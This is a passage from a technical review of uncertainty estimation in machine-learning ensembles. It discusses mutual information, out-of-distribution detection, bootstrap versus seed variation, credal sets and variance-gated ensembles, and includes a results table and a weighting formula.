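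MI also remains useful for choosing training data. In the active-learning experiments Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, total entropy was usually the better estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce uncertainty, but selecting examples by MI produced better models. They suggest this is because MI more closely tracks what one more example would reveal about the parameters, which is what matters when choosing the next example to label.

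### Unfamiliar inputs need not cause uncertainty

Even a perfect measure of knowledge uncertainty might be a poor detector of distribution shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because it has learned only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. It may also be uncertain how to label an ambiguous photograph that does come from the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that representing knowledge uncertainty, for example with an ensemble, doesn't remove this mismatch between the two kinds of uncertainty.

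The medical summaries are a milder example, since Malinin and Gales's English–German ensemble seemed to translate them well. If MI ranked a rare idiom from the news above these summaries, that ranking would lower its OOD detection score even though it correctly reflected what the models knew.

Distances from the training data have a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its internal representations of them overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had a ROC-AUC of only 53.7%. On ImageNet, keeping only the most useful dimensions of the representation raised the distance's score by more than ten points on average. But those dimensions differed from one OOD set to another, so an operator can't choose them without examples of the shift.

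The objection undermines MI as a general detector, but not as a definition or an estimate. MI can still work well in practice if the shifts that occur make models disagree, as shuffled English does. For an operator who wants to catch bad translations, a missed input matters only if the system also translates it badly, as it does when it copies French input.

The same distinction complicates the evidence against MI. Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether estimates of knowledge uncertainty detected corrupted images. A low score can mean that the estimate is wrong, or that the models had learned enough to cope with the corruption. The first explanation is more plausible here because the corruption reduced accuracy considerably.

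### What an ensemble estimates

Jain and Bates offer a partial defence of ensembles by asking how much predictions would vary if the training data had been different. The bootstrap imitates different training data by giving the training examples random weights and refitting the model. Repeating this many times produces a set of models, and the usual formula gives their MI. Jain and Bates prove that this value approaches the Bayesian MI as the training set grows, if the model can represent the truth and meets some technical conditions.

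For neural networks, part of the bootstrap estimate comes from reweighting the data and part comes from the random seed, which makes networks differ even when they are trained on the same data. An ordinary ensemble varies only the seed, so it may miss most of the uncertainty caused by limited data.

They measured the two parts by making several reweighted copies of each training set and training a full ensemble on each copy. The table compares the average size of each quantity with the seed part of the bootstrap estimate, using the slope of a fitted line. The last column shows how similarly an ordinary ensemble and the seed part ranked the test inputs.

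| Training data | Models per ensemble | Reweighting part / seed part | Ordinary ensemble / seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was always larger, and ordinary ensembles captured most of it. Together, the slopes imply that an ordinary ensemble's estimate is very roughly 55% to 80% of the full bootstrap estimate. The high rank correlations matter more for detection.

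This supports using ensembles to estimate MI, but it does not show that MI measures all of the models' reducible loss. The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth, so it leaves out errors that all members share because of their design or training. In language models, those errors made up most of the reducible loss. The two results are compatible because Jain and Bates compared the ensemble with the Bayesian MI, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared it with the models' actual error.

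The large seed part is also hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge uncertainty comes from missing data. Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than extra training examples would. Some of the measured knowledge uncertainty is therefore instability in training, which averaging over more models can reduce without new information about the task. Jain and Bates say they do not try to settle whether MI is the best measure.

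### Alternative measures

Wimmer and colleagues discuss more general ways to represent ignorance than a single probability distribution, including sets of distributions. With such a set, a learner that had no information would assign "Kommst" the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 100%, while one that had learned the ambiguity would assign it 50%. The two states would look different even though both are evenly balanced. But a set built from an ensemble's predictions would still miss mistakes that the ensemble's members share.

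Variance-gated ensembles, a newer proposal by Gillis and colleagues, give up part of the original aim for a more practical score. They concentrate on the two most probable classes, because disagreement about improbable ones rarely affects whether to trust a prediction. The score combines the gap in probability between those two classes with how much the members' probabilities vary, so a large gap counts for less if the members disagree about it.

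They also use the variation to adjust the predictions themselves. For each class, they calculate a weight

Γ = 1 − exp(−p̄ / (k s))

where p̄ is the average probability, s is its standard deviation across members and k is a setting that the system can learn. They multiply each member's probabilities by these weights and rescale them to sum to one. If two models give "Kommst" 90% and 50%, then with k = 1 the weights are 0.92 for "Kommst" and 0.65 for "Kommen". The adjustment therefore favours "Kommst", which has the higher average relative to its variation.

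Gillis and colleagues report results competitive with the entropy-based measures. They also present their method as an alternative to the expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) that needs less computation. Comparing every pair of members makes the computation for EPKL grow with the square of the ensemble size, M. The advantage of their method is smaller if one instead calculates EPKL by subtracting data uncertainty from the average cross-entropy, because both terms need only one calculation per member. Their version of EPKL leaves out the comparison of each member with itself, but this only multiplies the result by M/(M − 1).
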